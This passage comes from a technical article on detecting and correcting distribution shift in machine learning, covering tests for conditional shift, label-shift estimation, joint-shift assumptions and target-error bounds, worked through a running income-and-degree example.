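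They also shifted the data gradually from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to a mixture in which half the images came from another set, USPS. DetectShift found a shift in the inputs but none in p(y|x). Reweighting the MNIST images to correct for the input shift improved a classifier's predictions on the mixture. The failure to detect a conditional shift is weaker evidence than this improvement, because each test set had only about 310 images and the model of p(y|x) had also been trained on target images. Where the source has no similar images, this model learns the target's labelling rule, so the redrawn labels resemble the real ones and the test can't detect a shift.

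Another experiment created label shift in two image datasets and a set of Amazon reviews by dividing each class unequally between source and target. Except when the shift was very small, DetectShift correctly found a change in p(y|x) and none in p(x|y). The accuracy-based tests did not detect the change in p(y|x).

DetectShift also found every kind of shift in Brazilian school-leavers' mathematics scores from 2018 to 2020, compared with 2017. Here the model of p(y|x) assumed Gaussian errors around a fitted prediction. If the real errors are not Gaussian, the conditional test can reject even when nothing has changed.

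### Conditional shift as conditional independence

Let D again be the domain of a record in the pooled data. There is no conditional shift exactly when the label and the domain are independent given the inputs (Y ⊥ D | X), or equivalently, when the mutual information I(Y; D|X) is zero. Any test of conditional independence can therefore serve as a test for conditional shift.

The generalized covariance measure is a simple example. It predicts y and D from x, multiplies the two prediction errors for each record and averages the products. Without conditional shift, the true average is zero. With equal numbers of records from each domain, it is proportional to the average of b(x) − a(x), the target's mean label at x minus the source's, over the shared distribution used by Cai and colleagues. The measure doesn't use a density ratio, so rare inputs cannot dominate the average. But positive and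 negative differences at different inputs can cancel, and the measure doesn't detect changes in the spread of y.

Tests of conditional independence cannot be applied directly to two samples, because they usually assume that each record's domain is random, whereas an analyst comparing two samples has a fixed number of records from each. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, solve this by randomly choosing how many records to keep from each domain and discarding the rest. In one setting with 2,000 records per domain, this keeps 3,785 of the 4,000.

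In one simulation, the step reduced the false-alarm rate of RCIT, a fast kernel-based test, from 50% to 5%, but raised the rate of a test that used random forests from 4% to 28%. Lee and colleagues show that the generalized covariance measure does not need the step if the two prediction functions are known.

### Why every test needs assumptions

In 2020 Shah and Peters proved that conditional independence cannot be tested without assumptions when x is continuous. Lee and colleagues extended the result to two samples of fixed size. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every pair of domains with the same p(y|x), its power against every conditional shift is also at most 5%, however large the shift or the samples, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. Comparing input marginals is easier because a permutation test can control false alarms without assumptions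 and still detect many shifts.

A construction with a binary label shows why. Suppose x is a person's exact age, y is whether they are in the higher income group, and p(y|x) differs between the domains. Suppose we then divide the age scale into one-second intervals and, within each interval, move the ages of people in the higher income group into the first half and everyone else's into the second half. No age changes by more than a second, but age now determines income group by the same rule in both domains. There is therefore no conditional shift, and the domains differ only in their input marginals.

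As the intervals get shorter, any given test's rejection rate on the altered data approaches its rate on the original data. The altered data have no conditional shift, so a 5%-level test can reject at most 5% of the time on them. Its power on the original data therefore cannot exceed 5% either.

Assuming that p(y|x) is smooth rules out this construction, because the altered p(y|x) jumps between 0 and 1 over tiny distances. The altered density ratio of the inputs also jumps, so a test can instead assume that this ratio is easy to estimate. DetectShift assumes an accurate model of p(y|x). The problem doesn't arise when the inputs take only a few values, as in the degree example, because an analyst can compare the labels separately at each value.

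### What each test has to estimate

*Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes and modifies a rank-based test by Hu and Lei. Hu and Lei's test uses one part of the data to estimate the density ratio of the inputs and a score, q(y|x)/p(y|x), for how typical a label is of the target. It then uses the rest to compute, for each target record, the weighted share of source records with a higher score, counting ties as a half on average. The weights come from the estimated density ratio and make the distribution of the source inputs match the target's.

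Without conditional shift, these shares average one half if the weights are exact, even when the score is wrong. A bad score therefore only reduces the test's power, but false alarms can occur if the weights are wrong. In Target B, with exact scores and weights, the shares average 0.35.

Wu and colleagues replace the density-ratio weights with kernel weights, so that each target record is compared mainly with nearby source records. The bandwidth h controls how close those records are. A large h brings records with different inputs into the comparison, while a small h leaves few records to compare. With ten inputs, halving h reduces the number of nearby records by a factor of about 1,000. As h approaches zero, the p-value for a single record becomes a random number, which is still valid but contains no information.

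Lee and colleagues also use density-ratio weights, but then run an ordinary two-sample test. After weighting, the two joint distributions differ only if p(y|x) differs. One version of the test trains a classifier to tell the weighted samples apart. Its best possible accuracy is (1 + C)/2, where C is the average total variation between the conditionals. For Target B, this is 60%. Another version computes a weighted MMD, which in theory tolerates larger errors in the density ratio. In their experiments, both versions use 80% of the data to estimate the ratio, leaving only 20% for each round of testing.

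Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, test for conditional shift without using density ratios. They train a generative model of y given x in each domain, then use each model to generate labels at the other domain's inputs. If p(y|x) is the same in both domains, real and generated labels at the same inputs should have the same distribution.

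The test statistic multiplies the difference between real and generated data in one domain by the corresponding difference in the other, using functions of the data chosen to make the average product large. Without conditional shift, the bias from imperfect models depends on the product of their errors, so each error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records per domain. The search for these functions may not reach the true maximum, and the theory does not account for this.

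| Test | What must be accurate to avoid false alarms | What else affects power |
|---|---|---|
| DetectShift | Model of p(y\|x) | Joint density ratio |
| Hu and Lei's rank test | Density ratio of the inputs | Ratio of the two conditionals |
| Localized conformal test | Comparisons between nearby inputs | Ratio of the two conditionals |
| Weighted classifier or MMD | Density ratio of the inputs | Classifier or kernel |
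| Generative-model test | Product of the two models' errors | Each model's error |

### How the tests perform when overlap is weak

Lee and colleagues compared twelve tests on simulated data with ten Gaussian inputs, four of which differ in mean by one standard deviation between the domains. The two marginal input distributions overlap by 32%. In a second version, they truncated every input to between −0.5 and 0.5, which bounds the density ratio. The label is a linear function of the inputs plus heavy-tailed noise, and the conditional shift adds 0.5 to every label in one domain. The table gives each test's rejection rate over 500 repetitions at the largest sample size, 2,000, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

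| Test | False alarms, weak overlap | Power, weak overlap | False alarms, strong overlap | Power, strong overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted MMD | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Weighted classifier | 2.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 99.0% |
| Hu and Lei's rank test | 3.0% | 68.8% | 6.2% | 99.6% |
| Generalized covariance measure | 4.4% | 70.2% | 6.0% | 93.0% |
| RCIT | 4.8% | 61.0% | 4.0% | 96.2% |
| Conditional MMD with smoothing | 5.6% | 49.0% | 8.2% | 100% |

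All six tests nearly always detect the shift when overlap is strong, but the weighted MMD and the weighted classifier almost never detect it when overlap is weak. Truncation also makes the labels easier to predict, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

Smaller samples produced more false alarms. With a sample size of 200 and no conditional shift, RCIT rejected in 17% of runs under weak overlap, and the weighted classifier rejected in 22% even under strong overlap.

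The ranking also depends on what changes between domains. In another simulation, the noise becomes much smaller in one domain and one input stops affecting the label. That input has mean zero in both domains, so the average label difference is also zero. At a sample size of 2,000 with weak overlap, the generalized covariance measure detected the change in 4% of runs, while RCIT detected it in 98%. RCIT also took at most 0.2 seconds on real data where the conditional MMD took more than 300 seconds.

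Gao and colleagues tested domains with much less overlap. In their hardest case, each of 100 inputs differs in mean by 0.4 standard deviations, so the domains share only about 5% of their probability, compared with 65% for five such inputs. Each domain has 1,000 records, and the conditional shift doubles the standard deviation of the label noise.

The next table shows each test's false-alarm rate, then its power after its threshold is reset so that it rejects 5% of the time when there is no shift. The three versions of Hu and Lei's test differ in how they estimate density ratios.

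| Test | 5 inputs: false alarms / power | 100 inputs: false alarms / power |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, mixture density network | 4.2% / 30.2% | 4.0% / 31.4% |
| Generative, diffusion model | 4.4% / 60.4% | 5.0% / 49.2% |
| Hu and Lei, kernel logistic regression | 2.2% / 99.8% | 39.8% / 8.0% |
| Hu and Lei, linear logistic regression | 6.0% / 5.6% | 53.2% / 3.6% |
| Hu and Lei, likelihood ratio | 6.8% / 5.0% | 5.6% / 4.8% |

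With 100 inputs, two versions of Hu and Lei's test usually can't distinguish a conditional shift from a covariate shift. The linear version had a false-alarm rate of 53%, even though a linear model can represent the logarithm of the true input density ratio exactly. Its rate was 6% when the 100 inputs had the same distribution in both domains, so the false alarms probably arise because the ratio is hard to estimate with so little overlap. The type of density-ratio model also matters on real data. Using samples from a table of superconductors with 81 features, Lee and colleagues found that several tests raised too many false alarms with linear logistic regression, and that kernel logistic regression largely corrected this.

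The generative test kept its false-alarm rate near 5%, but it was often less sensitive than Hu and Lei's test. With five inputs, the kernel version of Hu and Lei's test detected the change in noise almost every time. With 100 inputs and a shift of 0.3 in the mean label, the likelihood-ratio version had 100% power, while the generative test had 7% to 9%. Better generative models would not fix this, because the test had only 8% power even with the true conditional distributions. A likely reason is that the statistic multiplies two differences, so halving a small conditional shift reduces the signal to about a quarter.

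The generative test has an advantage when the label has several components. When the noise doubled in three labels at once, the diffusion-model version detected the change in every run with 100 inputs, compared with 49% of runs for one label. Gao and colleagues also built groups of face photographs with similar distributions of age and of gender but opposite relationships between the two. Testing age and gender together nearly always detected the difference, while testing gender alone had almost no power.

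In another experiment, Gao and colleagues predicted age from image features and compared full face photographs with increasingly damaged versions, using 2,000 images in each group. The generative test rejected equality in more than 75% of runs when only the corners of the damaged images remained, and in every run when random noise replaced the image. They count these as clear cases of different conditionals. But the features of random noise probably lie far from those of any face, which would violate the test's assumption that the domains overlap. Each generative model would then have to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data, and the test could reject because the extrapolation is wrong, even though p(y|x) cannot be compared on those inputs.

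## Label shift and what it does to p(y|x)

When a test finds that p(y|x) differs between two domains, the cause may be only a change in how common each label is. Under label shift, p(x|y) stays the same, so Bayes' rule determines exactly how p(y|x) changes with the label frequencies. Anyone who knows the new frequencies can correct a model's predictions without retraining it, and unlabelled target data are often enough to estimate them.

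### The Bayes correction

Let w(y) = q(y)/p(y), so that w(y) is 2 if label y is twice as common in the target. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x)/p(y). Under label shift the target has the same p(x|y), so

q(y|x) = q(y) p(x|y) / q(x) = w(y) p(y|x) × p(x)/q(x)

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every label, so it only makes the probabilities at x sum to 1. The new p(y|x) is therefore proportional to the old one times w(y):

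q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ w(k) p(k|x), summed over all labels k

Target D has the same source as Targets A to C. Half the people in that source have higher incomes, and graduates make up 90% of people with higher incomes and 10% of people with lower incomes. These two graduate shares are the same in Target D, but 90% of people there have higher incomes, so w(1) = 1.8 and w(0) = 0.2.

With two labels, the correction multiplies the odds of y = 1 by w(1)/w(0) at every input. Here that factor is 9. Graduates' odds of a higher income go from 9 to 81, which raises their chance from 0.9 to 0.988. Non-graduates' odds go from 1/9 to 1, which raises their chance from 0.1 to 0.5.

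Under label shift, how much p(y|x) changes depends on how well the features predict y. If x determines y, every probability is 0 or 1 and stays the same when p(y) changes, so label shift causes no conditional shift. If x is unrelated to y, p(y|x) equals p(y) and changes by the same amount.

### Splitting the divergence by labels

As mentioned earlier, the joint divergence also splits by labels:

KL(Q_XY‖P_XY) = KL(Q_Y‖P_Y) + Σ q(y) KL(Q_X|y‖P_X|y)

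The first term is the label part. The second is the p(x|y) part, which is zero under label shift. The table shows both splits for three targets.

| | Target A | Target B | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint KL from the source | 0.368 | 0.255 | 0.368 |
| Split by inputs: input part | 0.368 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Split by inputs: conditional part, for p(y\|x) | 0 | 0.255 | 0.146 |
| Split by labels: label part | 0.222 | 0.082 | 0.368 |
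| Split by labels: p(x\|y) part | 0.146 | 0.173 | 0 |

Target D swaps the inputs and labels of Target A, where only the share of graduates changed. The joint divergence is the same for A and D, and the p(y|x) part is positive for both B and D, so neither number identifies a label shift. The p(x|y) part does, because it is zero only for D. DetectShift found the same pattern in its label-shift experiment.

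Likewise, a zero conditional part points to covariate shift. If both p(y|x) and p(x|y) have changed, as in Target B, neither the covariate shift nor the label shift assumption holds. Both conditionals can stay the same in a shifted target only if some combinations of input and label never occur, as when x determines y.

### Avoidable loss without a drop in performance

The rule y = x is wrong for 10% of people with higher incomes and 10% of people with lower incomes, so its error is 10% in Target D, as in the source. The log loss of the source's best predictor also stays at 0.325. A team that tracks either measure would see no problem.

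The corrected predictor would have a log loss of only 0.179. The old predictor's loss is 0.146 higher, and this difference is the conditional part, or the old predictor's regret. This avoidable loss doesn't show up as a drop in performance because incomes in Target D are also easier to predict, which lowers the loss by the same amount.

Half of non-graduates in Target D have a higher income, so the correction doesn't lower the error rate there, just as retraining didn't in Target B. If the share of people with a higher income rose to 95%, the best rule would be to predict a higher income for everyone. That rule would be wrong for 5% of people, while y = x would still be wrong for 10%.

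### Estimating the weights without target labels

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. They argue that the true rate is probably higher, because the classifier's predictions still reflect the 0.1% rate in its training data.

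We can use the classifier's known error rates to turn this suspicion into an estimate. Suppose it flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the others. If r is the true pneumonia rate in January, then 0.6r + 0.0004(1 − r) = 0.05, which gives r = 8.3%. This calculation assumes label shift. Pneumonia must look the same on an X-ray in January as before, or the 60% figure would no longer apply.

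Lipton and colleagues call the general method black-box shift estimation. Write ŷ for the classifier's prediction. Since ŷ depends only on x, and p(x|y) hasn't changed, the classifier confuses the labels at the same rates in both domains. For each possible prediction i,

q(ŷ = i) = Σ p(ŷ = i, y = j) w(j), summed over all labels j

The left-hand side comes from counting predictions on unlabelled target records. The probabilities on the right form the confusion matrix, which one can estimate from labelled source records kept out of training. Inverting the matrix gives the weights. In Target D, the equations are

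0.18 = 0.45 w(0) + 0.05 w(1)

0.82 = 0.05 w(0) + 0.45 w(1)

and the solution is w(0) = 0.2 and w(1) = 1.8, as it should be.

Besides label shift, the method requires that every label in the target also occurs in the source and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, but a weak classifier makes the estimate noisier. In the income example, the estimated share of higher incomes is (share predicted − 0.1)/0.8, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted share becomes an error of 1.25 points. With a classifier that predicts a higher income for 55% of people who have one and 45% of people who don't, the same error would become ten points.

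Noise can make a weight negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, report a range for each weight instead of a single value. They put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share, then keep all non-negative weights that satisfy the equations for some values inside those intervals. They use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each weight. With only 100 records from each domain, prediction sets that ignored this uncertainty and used the point estimates contained the true label much less often than the intended 90% of the time.

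The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to this problem in 2002. It uses the predicted probabilities instead of just the predicted classes. Under label shift, the target's input marginal must be p(x) Σ w(y) p(y|x). The method chooses the weights that make this formula fit the target inputs best, by maximizing

E_Q[ ln Σ w(y) p(y|x) ], with w(y) ≥ 0 and Σ w(y) p(y) = 1

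One way to find the maximum is to start from the source's label frequencies, apply the Bayes correction to every target record, average the corrected predictions to get new frequencies, and repeat. In Target D, the estimated share of higher incomes starts at 0.5, rises to 0.756, then 0.838, then 0.868, and converges to 0.9.

Garg, Wu and colleagues prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that this works if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from the predicted probabilities, is invertible. A classifier is calibrated if, among records with the same predicted probabilities, the labels occur with those probabilities. Suppose an overconfident classifier gives graduates a 0.99 chance of a higher income and non-graduates 0.01, when the true source values are 0.9 and 0.1. Maximum likelihood then puts the share of higher incomes in Target D at 0.83. Inverting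 the confusion matrix still gives 0.9, because the overconfidence doesn't change the predicted classes.

With good calibration, maximum likelihood is usually more accurate. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, its mean squared error was between a tenth and a half of black-box estimation's, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the gap to the information black-box estimation loses by reducing each prediction to a single class. When they restricted maximum likelihood to the same confusion matrix, the two methods performed about equally well. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a method that instead updates the label frequencies after each record, and reports better results than maximum likelihood on two standard image datasets.

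These results are for a limited number of classes. With a numerical label, the inputs may not determine the label distribution. In Tasche's example, the label can be any real number and x takes only two values. The iterative method was run from three different starting points. It matched the target inputs almost perfectly each time, but its three estimates of the label distribution were clearly different.

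### When p(x|y) has also moved

If p(x|y) has changed, the equations usually still have a solution, but it is wrong. In target A, the rule y = x predicts a higher income for the 90% who are graduates, so the estimated share of higher incomes is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.8 = 100%, while the true share is 82%. A model corrected with this estimate would give everyone a 100% chance of a higher income, which would raise the error from 10% to 18% and make the log loss infinite.

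In Target B, the share of higher incomes has fallen from 50% to 30%, but the estimate shows no shift. Both weights are 1 because the share of graduates is the same as in the source.

Lipton and colleagues point out that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unrecorded variable affects both x and y. They suggest testing for label shift by weighting the source records by the estimated w(y) and using MMD to compare their inputs with the target's. A difference much larger than sampling error is evidence against label shift. For example, if each of two classes has a bell-shaped distribution of x, no weighting of the two can match a target distribution with three peaks.

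A good match does not confirm label shift. In the degree example, the check passes for any share of graduates between 10% and 90%. If 82% of people in the target are graduates, label shift and covariate shift both fit exactly, but label shift implies that 90% of people have a higher income, while covariate shift implies 76%.

### Factorizable joint shift

Several weaker assumptions allow more than the label frequencies to change. Each restricts what the density ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) can depend on.

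| Assumption | Form of the density ratio |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift | u(x) |
| Label shift | w(y) |
| Factorizable joint shift | u(x) v(y) |
| Generalised label shift | w(y), for pairs (z, y) in which z is computed from x |
| Sparse joint shift | a function of y and a few of the features |

*Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) introduced the product form to cover covariate shift and label shift together. Tasche shows that any factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The covariate shift does not change p(y|x), so the Bayes correction still applies with v(y) in place of w(y). v(y) generally differs from w(y) because the covariate shift changes the label frequencies again.

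With two labels, this means the odds of y = 1 change by the same factor at every input, so the ratio between the odds at different inputs stays fixed. In the source, graduates' odds of a higher income are 81 times those of non-graduates. The ratio is also 81 in Targets A and D, but it is 9 in Target B, so Target B is not a factorizable joint shift.

The target's inputs alone do not determine v(y). If 82% of the target are graduates, one can multiply the odds by 1, by 9 or by any other positive factor and still match the inputs. Knowing the overall label frequencies as well determines the factor. If official statistics put the share of higher incomes at 83.6%, the factor has to be 3, and the chances of a higher income are 0.964 for graduates and 0.25 for non-graduates. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), an earlier paper by Tasche, proves that the solution is unique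 for binary labels. For general labels, Tasche gives an iterative method but no proof that it converges.

When the label frequencies are unknown, Tasche narrows the possibilities by requiring v(y) to equal w(y). The maximum-likelihood method for label shift then applies unchanged. In the example with 82% graduates, this leaves Target D as the only solution in which both labels still occur. The requirement allows some changes in p(x|y), but for given label frequencies the corrected p(y|x) is the same as under label shift. So if the requirement holds and only p(y|x) matters, a poor match between the weighted source inputs and the target inputs is harmless.

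### Generalised label shift

Label shift is implausible when the two domains look different, as with computer-generated images and real photographs of the same objects. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues assume instead that some representation z, computed from x, has the same p(z|y) in both domains. For handwritten digits from two sources, z might be the outline of each digit.

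If z satisfies the assumption and a classifier that uses only z has an invertible confusion matrix, the same equations determine the weights w(y) uniquely. Inverting the matrix can be unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for the non-negative weights that come closest to solving the equations. The target's p(y|z) is then proportional to w(y) times the source's p(y|z). It equals the target's p(y|x) only if z keeps all the information in x about y. Tasche notes that if this is true in both domains, the shift is also a factorizable joint shift.

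Finding the right z is harder. A constant z satisfies the assumption for any two domains but carries no information about the label. Without target labels, one can only check whether the weighted source distribution of z matches the target's. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a match is sufficient for the assumption to hold if each label has its own region of z, the same one in both domains. Otherwise the distributions can match even when the assumption fails. In the earlier Wasserstein example, the labels are completely swapped, yet the distributions match perfectly when both weights equal 1.

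### Sparse joint shift

Target B fits none of the assumptions so far, because the change affects only graduates. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) allows the label and a few features to change together in any way, but assumes that the distribution of the other features, given the label and the shifted features, stays fixed. In the paper's example, each state in effect has its own label shift. More customers leave a company in some states and fewer in others, but within each state the customers who leave look the same as before.

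If degree were the only feature, there would be no other feature whose relationship to income could stay fixed. But suppose the survey also records home ownership, and that 80% of people with higher incomes and 30% of people with lower incomes own a home, whether or not they have a degree. In the source, 75% of graduates own a home, and in Target B 55% do. If r is the proportion of graduates in Target B with higher incomes, then 0.8r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.55, so r = 0.5. We can now use unlabelled data to detect a conditional shift that we could not detect from degrees alone.

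This answer is unique only if we know that degree is the shifted feature. The same unlabelled data also fit a target in which graduates' chance of a higher income is still 0.9 and home ownership has changed instead, falling from 80% to 57.5% among people with higher incomes. To rule out such alternatives, Chen and colleagues need features outside both the true set of shifted features and any other set of the permitted size. No label's distribution over those features can be a weighted combination of the other labels' distributions. With one shifted feature, this requires at least three features in total.

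Chen and colleagues estimate the shift by looking for weights that depend on the label and a few features and make the source inputs match the target's. In one test, they simulated a new COVID-19 variant by raising the rate of positive tests from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger people. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. The estimated change was 16.7 points with their method, 26.3 assuming label shift, and 1.6 assuming covariate shift.

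The advantage was smaller on real shifts. For pairs of states in the income data, the root mean square error of the estimated accuracy change was 1.9 and 2.4 points for two versions of the paper's method, 3.0 for estimates that assumed label shift, and 3.4 for estimates that assumed covariate shift. In health-insurance data divided by year, the two versions had errors of 1.7 and 2.2 points, and the simpler label shift assumption gave an error of 2.1, slightly better than the second version.

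## Bounding the target error

Label shift and related assumptions make it possible to estimate the target error, but the estimate is right only if the assumption holds. Some upper bounds on the error hold for any shift between domains that overlap. Unlabelled data can supply one part of such a bound, but the other part depends on the change in p(y|x).

### Splitting the bound

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M. For the error rate, M = 1. At an input x, the two conditional risks differ by

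R_Q(x) − R_P(x) = Σ [q(y|x) − p(y|x)] ℓ(y, f(x)), summed over labels y

The positive differences in brackets add up to the total variation between the two conditionals at x, and each one multiplies a loss of at most M. The negative differences can only lower the sum. So R_Q(x) exceeds R_P(x) by at most M times the total variation at x. Averaging over the target's inputs gives the split bound:

target risk ≤ Σ q(x) R_P(x) + M · C

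As before, C is the total variation between the source and target conditionals, averaged with target weights. We can estimate the first term, the reweighted source risk, using only labelled source records and unlabelled target records, so C contains everything that remains unknown.

The same argument applied to whole pairs (x, y) gives the joint bound:

target risk ≤ source risk + M · TV(P_XY, Q_XY)

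The table applies both bounds to the rule y = x, which has an error of 10% in the source.

| | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted source risk | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.144 |
| Split bound | 10% | 30% | 14% | 24% |
| Joint total variation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Joint bound | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Actual error | 10% | 30% | 14% | 10% |

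For Target A, the joint bound is 50% because it counts the entire increase in the share of graduates as possible error. The split bound counts only the increase's actual effect on the error, which is zero. In the first version of the example, where graduates were the noisier group, reweighting raises the source risk from 20% to 26%. The conditional term adds 16 points, which gives the actual error of 42%, while the joint bound gives 50%.

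The split bound can still be loose. In Target D, where only the label frequencies changed, the rule y = x makes more mistakes among non-graduates and fewer among graduates. The two effects cancel, but both changes add to C as possible increases in error.

The split bound can also be larger than the joint bound. In the earlier example where the 1% of people with higher incomes obtained degrees, a model that predicts a lower income for everyone is wrong 1% of the time in both domains. The joint bound is 2% and the split bound is 3%, because C is almost twice the joint distance. Both bounds are valid, so one can use whichever is lower.

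Estimating C requires labelled target records, and with enough of them, one can measure the model's error directly. But C does not depend on the model, so a single estimate applies to every model, including ones not yet trained. Without target labels, one can still assume a limit on C and calculate the resulting bound on the target error.

If the available estimate is a KL divergence, Pinsker's inequality converts it. The total variation between two distributions is at most √(KL/2), and averaging over inputs gives

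C ≤ √(conditional KL / 2)

The conversion makes the error bound much looser. For Target B, the conditional KL is 0.255, which gives a limit on C of 0.36 when its true value is 0.20, so the error bound rises from 30% to 46%. Once the conditional KL reaches 2, the limit on C is 1 and the error bound is useless.

### The joint-error term

Theorists were writing bounds with a conditional term by 2010. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, describe each domain by its input marginal and a labelling function, which for noisy binary labels is the chance that y = 1. With a(x) for the source's labelling function and b(x) for the target's, their first theorem is

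target error ≤ source error + 2 TV(P_X, Q_X) + average of |b(x) − a(x)|

The average uses source or target weights, whichever gives the smaller value. With target weights it equals C. (The factor of 2 is unnecessary for an error between 0 and 1.)

Ben-David and colleagues expected the gap between labelling functions to be small in practice, so they concentrated on the input term. They replaced total variation because nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions, and because it includes differences between the domains that could not cause errors for any classifier under consideration. Their replacement, written d below, is the largest difference between the domains in how often two classifiers disagree, taken over all pairs from a chosen class. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate d if the class is not too rich.

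Their second theorem, leaving out a term for sampling error, is

target error ≤ source error + d + λ

where λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. To prove it, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of f is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which f and h* disagree in the target. That rate is at most d higher than in the source, where f and h* disagree no more often than the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the theorem.

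In this theorem, the conditional shift no longer has its own term. In Target B the inputs have not changed, so d = 0. The best single rule is y = x, with errors of 10% and 30%, so λ is 40% and the bound is 50%. Noisy labels in both domains would make λ 20% even without any shift, and a hypothesis class with no good classifier would also raise λ. A large λ therefore does not show that p(y|x) has changed, and estimating λ requires target labels. For Target A the bound is 70%, which is even further from the true error of 10% than the joint bound is.

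*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) replaces λ with the gap between labelling functions, as in the first theorem of Ben-David and colleagues. This makes the conditional term explicit again. Unlike in that theorem, the input term is a version of d, so it can be estimated from unlabelled data. The bound covers only binary classification.

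Chen and Xia state the bound for any class of classifiers, but it also needs a condition on the class. Suppose y = x in both domains, and the share of graduates is 10% in the source and 90% in the target. Let the class contain only two rules, one that predicts a higher income for everyone and one that predicts it for nobody. Any two rules disagree about everyone or about no one, so the input term is zero. The conditional term is also zero. The second rule has an error of 10% in the source, so the bound on its target error is 10%, but its actual target error is 90%. The bound does hold if the class also contains the two labelling functions.

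### Why matching the inputs can raise the error

These theorems encouraged the methods mentioned earlier, which train a network to produce features z with the same distribution in both domains. Matching the distributions and keeping the source error low shrinks the first two terms of the bound. The third term, λ or the labelling gap, also depends on the features, and training can make it larger.

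Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single input. In the source, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that interval. In the target, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so the feature distributions match perfectly. But the label is now 1 above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. At each point, any classifier that uses these features is wrong in exactly one of the domains, so its two errors add up to 100%.

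A classifier with no source error therefore misclassifies every target case. λ has risen from 0 to 1, and the matching has turned a difference in inputs into a conditional shift at every z. This problem can't be detected from the training data, because the source error is zero, the features match, and the target labels are missing. If z were constant, the problem would be detectable because the source error would be high.

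Different label frequencies make some damage unavoidable. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) gives the lower bound that Zhao and colleagues proved:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (J_Y − J_Z)²

J_Y and J_Z are the Jensen-Shannon distances between the domains' label distributions and between their feature distributions. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the two distributions' average KL divergence from their equal mixture. The lower bound requires J_Y to be at least J_Z, and it rises as the features come closer together and J_Z falls. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that if the features match perfectly and the source error is zero, the target error is at least half of J_Y².

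This lower bound is weak. Half the people in the source have higher incomes, compared with 90% in Target D, so when the features match, the bound on the sum of the two errors is only 5%. Counting predictions gives a much stronger bound. Any classifier that uses matched features predicts a higher income for the same share of people in both domains. The true shares differ by 40 percentage points, so the two errors must add up to at least 40%. The rule y = x, which uses the unmatched input, has errors that add up to only 20%.

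Zhao and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind should also align the label frequencies. Doing so removes the lower bound but does not guarantee a good result. In their example with one input, half the labels in each domain are 1, and the errors in the two domains still add up to 100%.

### Chen and Xia's bound

The split bound needs the source's p(y|x) at the target's inputs, so it breaks down where the source has no such inputs. In the doctorate example, one would have to assume the maximum loss for the 20% of the target with a doctorate. Chen and Xia avoid this by using their paired shift, which compares the labels of matched source and target inputs. Their bound is

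target risk ≤ source risk + L_f L₂ × input cost + L₁ × paired shift

The input cost is the minimum value of the transport objective that determines the matching, including its penalty. L_f is the most that the model's prediction can change per unit of distance between inputs. L₂ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the prediction, and L₁ is the most that it can change per unit of change in the label.

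The proof compares the loss on a source case with the loss on its matched target case. Moving the input a distance d changes the prediction by at most L_f d, and therefore the loss by at most L_f L₂ d. Changing the label then adds at most L₁ times the distance between the labels. The proof pairs the labels within each match to minimize the average distance between them, so that average is the paired shift.

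Suppose every source input is a whole number, and the target has the same cases with 0.01 added to each input. The domains share no inputs, so the joint total variation is 1 and the joint bound is useless. Chen and Xia's bound, with a negligible penalty, exceeds the source risk by only 0.01 L_f L₂.

Where the domains do overlap, their bound can be much looser than the split bound. With the absolute loss |y − f(x)|, L₁ and L₂ are both 1, and the rule y = x has L_f = 1. The bound is exact for Target B, at 30%. For Target A, it is 10% + 40% + 32% = 82%, because the extra graduates count twice, once in the input term and once in the paired-shift term.

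The bound also depends on the choice of loss. For log loss with predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, L₁ is 4.6 and L₂ is 100. With these values, even a small input cost makes the bound very large, unless the model's predictions change very slowly with the input.

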